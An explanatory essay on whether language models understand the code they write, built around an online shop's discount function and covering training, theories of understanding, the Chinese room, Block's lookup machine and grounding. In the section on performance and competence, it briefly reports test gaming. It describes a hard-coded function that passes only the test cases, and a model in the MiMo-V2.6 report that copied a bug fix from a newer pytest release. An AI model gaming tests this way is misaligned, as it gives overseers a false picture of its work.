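# Do large language models understand the code they write? The example of an online shop's discount function

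## The discount function and what it could mean to understand it

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before it. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks, and models now routinely write computer programs. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether a model that writes a working program thereby understands anything. They disagree partly about models, and partly about what "understand" means and what exactly the model would have to understand.

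Take an online shop whose owner asks a model for a function, which is a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns an output. The function should apply the shop's discounts. The model writes this, in the programming language Python:

```python
def final_price(customer, price):
    if customer.age >= 65:
        return price * 0.80
    elif customer.is_member:
        return price * 0.90
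    else:
        return price
```

Customers aged 65 or over get 20% off. Younger customers who belong to the shop's membership scheme get 10% off, and everyone else pays the full price. On a price of 80, a 70-year-old pays 64 and a 30-year-old member pays 72. A 70-year-old member also pays 64, because Python checks the age first and, once that check succeeds, never reaches the line about membership. The discounts do not add up. (If they did, the 70-year-old member would pay 56 with 30% off in one go, or 57.60 with one discount applied after the other.)

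### How a model comes to write it

Models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The basic training objective is to estimate the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, appends it, and repeats the step. A mechanism called attention lets distant tokens influence the choice, so the owner's phrase "65 or over" can make `>=` more probable than `>` in the comparison even if the phrase appeared a hundred tokens earlier.

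The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text and code. Many developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI has done so for its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76.1% of it, and 409 billion tokens (6.89%) are code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. The underlying pool held 137 billion tokens of code, so the average file appeared in training about three times. The developers chose a version of the code collection filtered for educational value, which could plausibly include simple price calculators.

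Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow requests. The next stage, instruction tuning, trains it on examples of requests with good responses. For one version of Olmo 3, the developers used about 2.27 million examples, including about 467,000 Python exercises. Another model generated up to 16 responses to each exercise, and the developers kept the ones that passed test cases written by a third model.

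In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well relative to the others. Code suits this method because a computer can run each attempt against automated tests. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on Xiaomi's current model family, every training step uses 1,568 tasks and 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), the usual reward for code depends only on whether the program passes every test. Some developers instead use a graded reward, which in *ExecVerify* (2026) is the fraction of tests passed.

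Suppose the tests for the discount function are the three customers above. A version that applies both discounts to the 70-year-old member gets two of three right, so it scores 0 under the first scheme and 2/3 under the second. A version with `> 65` in place of `>= 65` gets full marks under both, although it would charge a 65-year-old non-member 80 instead of 64. A function that only checks for the three test customers and returns 64, 72 and 64 would also get full marks. Xiaomi's developers write that tests can miss required behaviour or reject valid programs, and they have a second system audit four attempts at each coding task for cases where the reward doesn't match the quality of the solution.

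None of this settles whether the model understands the function. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because pretraining rewards next-token prediction. This inference leaves out the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Rejecting it removes one objection to the claim that the model understands, but a training process that could produce understanding might still not have done so. Finding out requires studying the trained model.

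### Two things to understand

There are at least two separate things in `final_price` that a model might understand. One is the program's semantics, meaning which output it gives for each input. With *a* for age and *p* for price, the semantics fits in three lines:

- 0.8*p* if *a* ≥ 65
- 0.9*p* if *a* < 65 and the customer is a member
- *p* otherwise

None of this requires *a* to be a person's age or *p* to be an amount of money. The other target of understanding is the domain concepts, the concepts from the world the program serves: what a customer is, what it is to pay a price, and why taking 20% off counts as a favour to the buyer.

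Software engineers made this distinction long before language models, because they needed to explain what a person does when reading someone else's code. In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (1993), Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster wrote that people understand a program by relating its structures to their conceptual knowledge about the world. *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem*, an article on the same problem, gives an example similar to the shop. Saying that a program "reserves an airline seat" describes its purpose in terms that draw on a great deal of knowledge about flights and passengers. The line of code that makes the reservation is written in a small, strictly controlled vocabulary and does not by itself refer to any of that knowledge. Programmers need both descriptions, and they need to know which piece of code matches which concept.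 This is easy for `final_price`, because the concept of a senior discount matches the first condition and the line under it.

The function is easy to follow largely because of its names. *Program Comprehension* (1995), a draft encyclopedia entry, treats variable names and comments as informal hints about the problem a program solves, and warns that they tend to go out of date. For example, the shop might end its membership scheme and reuse the `is_member` field to mark newsletter subscribers. The program's semantics would not change, but anyone who relied on the name would be wrong about who gets 10% off.

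Psychologists who study programmers make a similar distinction. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* describes how Nancy Pennington, in 1987, separated a reader's program model, which represents the text of the program, from the domain model, which represents the things in the problem area and how they relate. In the theory of text comprehension that she adapted, readers do not necessarily build the second kind of representation.

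So a person can have one kind of understanding without the other. A student who knows the rules of Python but comes from a place with no shops could work out every output of `final_price`, even if someone renamed all the variables. A shopkeeper who has never seen code could explain why a shop gives pensioners a discount without knowing what `elif` does. There is no obvious reason why a model with one kind of understanding must also have the other.

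Text can also capture more of a program's semantics than of what "customer" means. Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, argue that understanding an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for computing something) should be treated separately from understanding language. People who deny that models understand language usually point to something missing from text, such as the real properties of the objects described or the intention to communicate. An algorithm can be represented precisely and completely in a programming language, so one might argue that a computer can observe all of it. If so, the argument that a model understands program semantics could succeed even if the argument that it understands "customer" fails.

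Reid and Vempala also propose a scale for the first target, with five levels. Applied to the discount function, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Give the right price in simple cases, such as 64 for the 70-year-old.
2. Show the steps that lead to it.
3. Write the function, or an unambiguous description of it.
4. Explain it to a new shop assistant, or produce an example with a given property, such as a customer who meets both conditions.
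5. Reason about changes. If the two conditions swapped places, would the new version agree with the old one on every input? (It would not: members aged 65 or over would pay 72 where they now pay 64.)

Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could reach the first three levels. The third is writing the code, which is what the model did for the shop owner. When they gave 23 students questions of this kind about two classical algorithms, average scores fell steadily from the first level to the fifth, so the scale seems to track something about difficulty for people.

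### What would count as understanding

Reid and Vempala define understanding by what it allows someone or something to do. Other researchers define it differently. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for stating such definitions openly, without defending any one of them. It treats understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, so a claim about understanding has to specify the system, the target and the relation.

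The system S could be language models as a class, one particular trained model, that model with access to a Python interpreter, or the model together with the shop owner who corrects it. The choice matters because a model that can run `final_price` on a few customers before handing over the code may catch an error it would otherwise have left in.

Chen and colleagues describe two core accounts of the relation. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having internal representations or algorithms that capture the structure of the target. ("Model" here means an internal model, as in "mental model", not a language model.) For the discount function, that might be an internal state that tracks the customer's age and makes membership irrelevant once the age condition holds. It is difficult to decide which internal properties matter and to detect them reliably. Another worry is that a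 representation could be present but have no effect on what the system does. If someone constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation, most people would hesitate to say they understood it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded the law.

On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. Philosophers have emphasized various abilities, including making predictions, solving problems and answering questions about what would happen if things were different. It is hard to infer a general ability from observed behavior, because any test covers finitely many cases, while the claim that a model understands the discount function covers every possible case. Chen and colleagues note that, in practice, researchers rarely treat a benchmark score as the whole of understanding. Researchers extend their tests to new and deliberately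 awkward cases, which only makes sense if the score is a sign of something broader.

Either account can add further requirements. Under a causal-history requirement, the representation or ability must have come about through the right connection to its target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. The system would be in exactly the same internal state if it had instead talked to a different Alex who was similar in every relevant way. If it still seems right that the system understands the first Alex and not the second, only its history can explain the difference. For the shop, the matching requirement would be that a model's use of "customer" traces back to actual customers in some suitable way, perhaps through the people who wrote the training text.

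An experience requirement demands that the system have some relevant subjective experience. The usual examples are emotional. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not experienced it, whether or not she knows the word. Few people would require an experience for understanding multiplication by 0.80, but someone might require one for understanding what it is to be unable to afford something. Chen and colleagues observe that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience, and that writers on AI mostly mention it either to reject the requirement or to deny that machines understand.

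### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

How strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim of understanding depends on which account of understanding we use. Chen and colleagues show this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP returns values from a stored, finite list of real measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so for 2 seconds it gives about 19.6 metres. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air friction, which affected LOOK-UP's measurements.

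Two scientists agree on all of these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal workings capture something about how the distances arise. More data from the same test would not resolve their disagreement, which is about whether the score is part of understanding or only evidence of it.

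On a model-based account, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP doesn't. Someone with an ability-based account need not agree with Dr Benchmark, and can also prefer EQUATION if they count performance on new cases. For 2.5 seconds, which is missing from the list, EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP fails. A causal-history requirement is harder to apply, because LOOK-UP's entries come directly from real falling objects, while the description of EQUATION leaves out where its formula came from. An experience requirement gives no ready answer for either system, though Chen and colleagues see some resemblance to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook.

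The same contrast is easy to build for discounts. In a shop whose till rounds every payment to a whole number, one system could store a table of past sales while another computes the three-line formula.

| Sale | Till charged | Stored table | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-year-old, price 80 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 70-year-old, price 79 | 63 | 63 | 63.20 |
| 30-year-old member, price 79 | 71 | 71 | 71.10 |
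| 70-year-old, price 90 (new) | 72 | no entry | 72 |

The table matches the till on all three sales it contains, while the formula matches on one. For the new sale, only the formula gives a price. If the shop raises the senior discount to 25%, changing one number in the formula gives the new price of 60 for the 70-year-old, but the table needs a new entry for every sale to an older customer.

A defender of tables could reply that the table is just too small. A complete table covering ages from 0 to 120, two membership states and every price from 0.01 to 1,000.00 would need 24.2 million rows, which an ordinary computer can hold. If the table were filled in from the formula, the two systems would give the same answer to every question about a price within that range. On a model-based account, they would still differ. On an ability-based account, the defender of the formula would have to point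 to other abilities, such as coping with the change to 25% or with a price of 1,200. This is probably the clearest case in which the two accounts differ, but it is rather artificial, since the number of possible programs and requests is far too large for such a table.

The function `final_price` uses a formula, as EQUATION does, but the model that wrote it may not work the same way. The model might have worked out the conditions from the owner's request, or it might have reproduced a function from its training data with a few names and numbers changed. In the second case, it would have retrieved an equation much as LOOK-UP retrieves a distance. Either process could produce the same seven lines.

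### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. Millière and Buckner call performance defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. A system can pass a test without having the capacity, or fail despite having it.

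Performance can exceed competence when the test items, or very similar ones, were in the training data, or when a shallow pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. Models memorise some training text word for word. But they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited, so they are not just giant lookup tables. The more careful sceptical position is that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on cases similar enough to what they have seen and are unreliable elsewhere. A discount function is a very familiar case, so a correct `final_price` is weak evidence for or against this position.

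Training on test results adds another difficulty. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and reinforcement learning makes passing the tests a target. *MiMo-V2.6* contains an example. The model was asked to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. It installed a newer release of pytest, in which the maintainers had already fixed the bug, and inspected the source code. A patch copied this way can pass the tests, but it is hardly evidence that the model could have worked out the fix from the bug report.

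A system can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the capacity in question. If a model wrongly returned 57.60 for the 70-year-old member, we couldn't tell from that number alone whether it had misjudged how `if` and `elif` work, or had understood both but been given a request that left unclear whether the discounts combine.

Millière and Buckner recommend two remedies. The first is to adopt the methods of careful experiments in cognitive science, with new materials and controls that rule out shortcuts. The second is to look for the internal mechanisms that cause the performance. With `final_price`, the first might mean giving the model a discount rule so odd that no shop is likely to have used it. The second might mean finding the internal state that represents the customer's age, altering it, and checking whether the predicted price changes from 64 to 80.

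## The argument that working code needs no understanding

A sceptic can accept that `final_price` works and still deny that it shows any grasp of discounts. Philosophers and linguists have given several versions of this reasoning, and for the shop it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model learned from the form of text and code, meaning the characters themselves and not the things they stand for.
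2. Learning from form is enough to produce working code such as `final_price`.
3. Form does not fix what "discount" or "customer" is about.
4. So working code does not show that the model grasps what a discount or a customer is.

If a system could write the function without knowing what a customer is, then writing the function does not show that it knows. This applies to people too. The student from a place with no shops could write `final_price` from a precise enough specification, so an employer who sees only her code cannot tell whether she has ever bought anything, and would be wrong to conclude that she hasn't.

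Many sceptics want the stronger conclusion that the model understands nothing, which requires three further claims. The first is that the model has only form to go on, and nothing else in its training or use makes up for what form leaves out. The second is that understanding requires the missing connection, which someone with a purely ability-based account would deny. The third is that the model fails to grasp what the program computes, which needs separate support because premise 3 concerns only customers and discounts. In their part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought that nobody had yet made the stronger case for natural language. They found it far from obvious that models trained on such data could achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

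### The Chinese room

The best-known support for premise 2 is older than language models. In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program answers that he did not, although this is not in the story. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's job.

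Searle imagines himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. In a version for the shop, the owner would write her request in Chinese, and Searle would follow the rules and produce a function whose names are all in Chinese characters, which Python allows. The function would work, but Searle wouldn't know that it was about shopping or, if he had never learned Python, that it was a program.

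Searle uses "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes his argument against it as follows. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

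Searle himself drew the strong conclusion that the computer has no understanding at all, because a program has only syntax (rules for handling symbols by shape) and no meaning. He held that any meaning its symbols seem to have comes from the people who write and use it. His argument does not depend on how a system got its program. He gave the same answer about a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. A man could run that simulation by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He would presumably have said the same about a trained neural network.

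The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block doubt that memorising the rules would turn the man into the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the result would be more like two people in one head. Cole imagines people outside asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what he had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle, and they would express memories and opinions that he doesn't have. On this view, Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the second person understands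 it. Searle complained that the only reason to believe in this second person is the quality of the answers, when the dispute is about whether good answers show understanding.

This seems right, but it supports only the conclusion about evidence. The systems reply shows that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "the man understands nothing", but it gives no positive reason to think that something does understand. Anyone who wants the strong conclusion still has to justify that step, while someone who claims only that good answers are inconclusive can accept the whole exchange.

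The robot reply makes a bigger concession. It accepts that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is, and proposes putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can learn as a child does. Searle first pointed out that this already gives up the idea that understanding is nothing but symbol manipulation. Then he put himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, some of the symbols he hands out move the arms, and he knows neither fact. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who otherwise defended computational theories of the mind, replied in 1980 that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection to the world. Some other connection might work, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. (By 1991 he had dropped this reply for another, that a man who carries out the steps by hand is not really running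 the program.)

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, made an objection that matters more for code. She denied that programs are pure syntax, because running one makes a machine do things. She thought this gave programs a "toehold in semantics" through what they cause rather than what they refer to. For `final_price`, that toehold would be the discounted price the program produces when it runs, and would not extend to customers.

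In 2010 Searle restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and of intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift. Someone who thinks understanding doesn't require experience could hold that running a program creates understanding without consciousness. The man's lack of any feeling of understanding would then be much weaker evidence that understanding is absent.

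### A machine that looks up its answers

A year later, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that does even less than Searle's man, who at least works through a set of rules. Block defended "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

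A typed conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways. Imagine that programmers write down every sensible one in advance and store them all in a machine. At each turn, the machine finds an entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it was plainly unintelligent. He accepted that intelligent beings could work differently from humans. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he said, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology was different. He claimed only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but traces this to its linguistic behaviour, not to the processes inside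 it.

A program can hold a short conversation with far less than a complete table. Block's example is a real program of about 200 lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. When someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

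A literal lookup table, like the one in Block's machine, can't explain how a model handles a request for code that nobody has made before. Suppose that requests are 20 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which makes 10⁶⁰ possible strings. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, a complete table would need 10⁴⁸ entries, while the pretraining mix of Olmo 3 has fewer than 10¹³ tokens. Millière and Buckner also report limits on memorisation. However, the shop owner's request is ordinary, so a model may still write `final_price` by adapting a stored function.

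Block's argument doesn't require real models to be tables. His machine is a counterexample to the idea that right answers amount to understanding by definition, and it doesn't have to be built to be one. But it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that real models lack understanding, because one imaginary machine's lack of understanding is little evidence about a model that works differently.

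### The octopus and the Java programs

Searle and Block both start from a machine that already performs perfectly. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, instead ask what a system could have learned. They use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, so understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. They argue that a system exposed only to form cannot learn this relation.

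Their main illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and, being very good at statistics, learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It may well succeed with small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies with the kind of congratulations B used to send. A accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help her.

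*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states the general worry that, without a connection to the world, a system's representations can have meaning only from someone else's perspective. Searle thought something similar. But he allows that a system without understanding could perform perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. People keep forming new intentions about a changing world, and the octopus can't have a reply stored for each of them. Premise 2 of the reconstructed argument, that form is enough for working code, is therefore hard to reconcile with Bender and Koller's view.

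If a model succeeds at an unfamiliar programming task, someone who shares Bender and Koller's view has to say that the task didn't require meaning, or that the model learned from more than form. Bender and Koller consider the first reply for machine translation. They write that if models trained on separate texts in two languages matched the best translation systems, this would seem to contradict their thesis, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A sceptic can likewise say that writing `final_price` doesn't require understanding, but this reply becomes harder to defend each time someone repeats it for another task.

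Bender and Koller also extend the argument to program semantics, which the stronger conclusion needs. They treat the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They themselves call this test ridiculous and unfair, because the training data don't show how to run anything. The equivalent for the shop would be a learner that has seen millions of Python functions. It could learn that `price * 0.80` often comes after `return`, but it is unclear how it would find out that `*` means multiplication.

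Bender and Koller's argument is better than the common one that a model can't understand because it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, and one set of experiments they cite shows why it fails. Researchers trained models only on text in which subject and verb are adjacent. The models still matched the verb to its subject in new sentences where many words separated the two. They were trained only to predict the next token, and nobody could have inferred this ability from that objective. Bender and Koller's argument rests instead on what the training data lack, and Millière and Buckner accept that data plausibly limit what a model can learn. Answering it requires looking at what code collections contain.

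### What an assertion can teach

Programmers publish tests along with their code. In Python, the word `assert` stops a program with an error if the condition after it is false. A test for the discount function might look like this:

```python
c = Customer(age=70, is_member=True)
assert final_price(c, 80) == 64
```

Programmers mostly keep tests that pass, so the second line is good evidence that its two sides have the same value. It also rules out the mistake of combining the two discounts. A collection of code that includes such tests contains examples of inputs and outputs, though they look like any other text.

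Bender and Koller accept that someone could learn the meaning of Java from tests if a human developer equips the learner to identify and interpret them. This condition looks easier to meet than they suggest for a model that predicts tokens. The 64 after `==` in a test is one of the tokens the model has to predict. If the next test has a price of 50, the correct continuation is 40, and a model that can work this out will make smaller errors in training than one that can't, even if nobody tells it what a test is. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually learn to work out such values.

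*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) bears on how much a learner could in principle get from tests. It studies an idealised learner that can pick any two expressions and any surrounding code, and ask an "oracle" whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner must use finitely many answers to give each expression a representation. A second procedure, which sees the surrounding code but can't consult the oracle, then has to decide from two representations whether the expressions have the same value. If it is always right, the learner has "emulated" the language.

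The positive result covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, such as simple arithmetic. The learner checks every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one that equals the target. It then uses that string's position in the order as the target's representation. For whole-number arithmetic, `8*8` and `60+4` both lead to `64`, so they get the same representation, while `80` gets a different one. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the target itself if no earlier string matches.

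This result doesn't cover `final_price`, because `price` can be 80 in one call and 79 in the next. For languages with variables, Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is sometimes impossible. To adapt their example to a shop, suppose that a discount applies only to prices below a limit, that all prices are whole numbers, and that the learner isn't given the limit or told whether there is one. It can only test whether `price < LIMIT` has the same value as `True` at individual prices, and it finds that it does at 80, 500 and 10,000. These results fit both a shop with no limit and a shop with a limit of 10,001, so the learner ends up with the same representations for both. But at a price of 10,001 only the shop with no limit gives the discount, so the learner is wrong about one of them. More tests only move the problem to a higher price, since the learner has to stop testing at some point.

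A sceptic's opponent might warn against reading too much into this proof, and the definitions partly support that view. They treat a single error at one very high price as complete failure, although someone can understand a rule and still make occasional mistakes applying it. The problem also disappears if someone tells the learner the limit or puts a ceiling on prices. With prices up to 1,000,000, a learner that halves the remaining range with each question finds the limit in about 20 questions. The proof is also not specific to language models, since a human programmer who had only the tests would face the same problem.

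Some of the idealisations favour the learner instead. A real model can't put questions to an oracle and has only the tests that programmers wrote. The formal setting also has no user input or outside data, whereas a real shop's function reads its customers from a database. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder still, but they prove nothing about it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that tests will be enough in every case, but it leaves open whether a model can learn what `final_price` computes.

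Tests also can't show that the code is about customers. A factory could use the same code, with different names, to slow a machine by 20% once its temperature reaches 65 degrees and by 10% if a warning light is on below that. Every assertion in the shop's tests would have a counterpart for the machine with the same numbers. The English words around the code do distinguish the two cases, but someone who accepts premise 3 would count those words as more form.

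### Training on executed code

Premise 1 fits Bender and Koller's definition of a language model better than it fits the models developers now release. In reinforcement learning on code, developers run the programs a model writes and use the results to train it. This provides the connection between code and behaviour that Bender and Koller removed from their Java example. They say that their argument does not apply to systems trained on tasks whose data go beyond form, and that a sophisticated enough system might learn some aspects of meaning from such tasks.

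They add a warning that also applies to code. BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Researchers then added items that negated part of the originals, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. A program that only recognises its three test customers exploits a similar weakness in its tests. A reward that depends only on passing every test also provides little information, at most one bit per attempt, and doesn't identify which line was wrong.

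Searle could answer that a test result is just one more symbol passed into the Chinese room. This objection is somewhat convincing as applied to understanding customers, because the `70` in a test record stands for the age of a person whom the model never encounters in training. It is less convincing for program semantics, which concern how a program turns some symbols into others. The 64 that the interpreter returns is the program's actual output, not a symbol for something else. Searle would still deny that processing this output amounts to understanding, but he could no longer object that the model had no contact with what the program does.

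No shopper takes part in any of this. The test customer is an object with an age and a membership flag, and nothing that happens in a real shop affects the test results. A comparable connection to shoppers would require a reward that depends on what they do, such as whether they complete a purchase or complain about the bill. Developers also train models on people's rankings of different answers. These people presumably shop too, and one of them might mark down an answer that describes a surcharge as a discount. This brings the model closer to customers than a test suite does, though it still learns from people's judgements of text.

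So premise 1 as it stands is false of current models, and their programming skill can't count as evidence for premise 2, since it wasn't produced from form alone. A sceptic can repair the argument by adding test results and human rankings to the things that don't determine what "customer" refers to. The conclusion about evidence then survives, because the test results would be the same for the factory's machine. The claim that the model understands nothing is harder to repair. To cover program semantics, it had to assume a learner that never sees what programs do. For "customer" and "discount", it now depends on a theory of reference, especially on whether a model's words can inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text.

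## Whether a model can mean anything by "customer" and "discount"

A word's grounding is its connection to what it stands for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have any grounding when they lead only to other symbols. He illustrated the problem with an example that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. A learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from nothing but a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads the learner only to other entries, never to the things the words stand for. People who already read Chinese can understand the entries because they learned what the words mean elsewhere.

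Definitions of the shop's vocabulary become circular just as quickly. A dictionary might define "discount" as a reduction in price, "price" as what a customer pays, and "customer" as someone who pays a price. A model turns words into vectors (long lists of numbers), and training places words from similar contexts close together, so "discount" probably ends up near "rebate". The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than dictionary entries, but being near "rebate" is still a relation between words. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that Harnad's problem returns for models, although they also argue that it has a solution.

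Grounding is weaker than understanding. The words on a printed sign that reads "20% discount for over-65s" refer to a discount, although the sign understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière think grounded internal states may be an important step towards understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it, and they do not claim that models understand language.

### The argument from intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words lack even the meaning that the sign's words have. Their reason is that what a word means on a given occasion depends on what the speaker intends, and models have no suitable intentions. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, and they often learn something by doing so.

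Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this because she believes the stuck object is an animal. It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about the equipment. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what she said to be false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended the animal, even though the other reading was more natural.

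"Discount" is ambiguous too. In finance, discounting a future payment means calculating what it is worth today. At an interest rate of 25% a year, a payment of 80 due in a year is worth 80/1.25 = 64 now, the same amount the 70-year-old pays in the shop. So the comment "apply the discount" above the line `return price * 0.80` could describe either calculation. If a human programmer wrote the comment, we could ask her which one she meant. If a model wrote it and nothing in the context showed which calculation was intended, Hattangadi and Schoubye would say that it meant neither.

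They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous in English. Any string of characters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which one the speaker is using. In their view, the speaker doesn't have to decide this consciously. An implicit intention, in their sense, is a link between an internal representation and what the speaker says, as when Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

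The claim that models lack such intentions is less secure. Hattangadi and Schoubye point out that tokens often cut across the meaningful parts of words, and that "bat" has the same vector in both its senses. But the vector is the same only at the start. Millière and Buckner explain that each layer of a model refines the vectors using the surrounding text, so "discount" near "pensioners" and "discount" near "interest rate" can lead to different internal states. Hattangadi and Schoubye also describe training as token prediction from start to finish, which leaves out reinforcement learning on the results of running code. None of this shows that models have intentions. But if an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains the output, researchers have to look for one in trained models, because a description of how text becomes tokens can't show whether a model has one.

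The shop owner's request for a discount for customers aged 65 or over also helps fix the meaning of "discount", because it rules out the financial sense before the model writes anything. Hattangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from someone else in this way. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and reports that someone said a bat was stuck, her word takes its sense from the earlier speaker, even if she doesn't know which sense that was. However, they insist that the borrower must also intend to use the word as the other person did.

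### Reference inherited from human speakers

Philosophers of language have long asked how much a speaker needs to know or intend to borrow a word's reference from others. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what many words refer to depends much more on their history and the community that uses them than on what the individual speaker knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view, called externalism, to models.

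They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about him is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. A model's training text comes from the same community, so its inputs are more than bare forms. They have a history that connects them to things, whether or not the model can tell what that history is.

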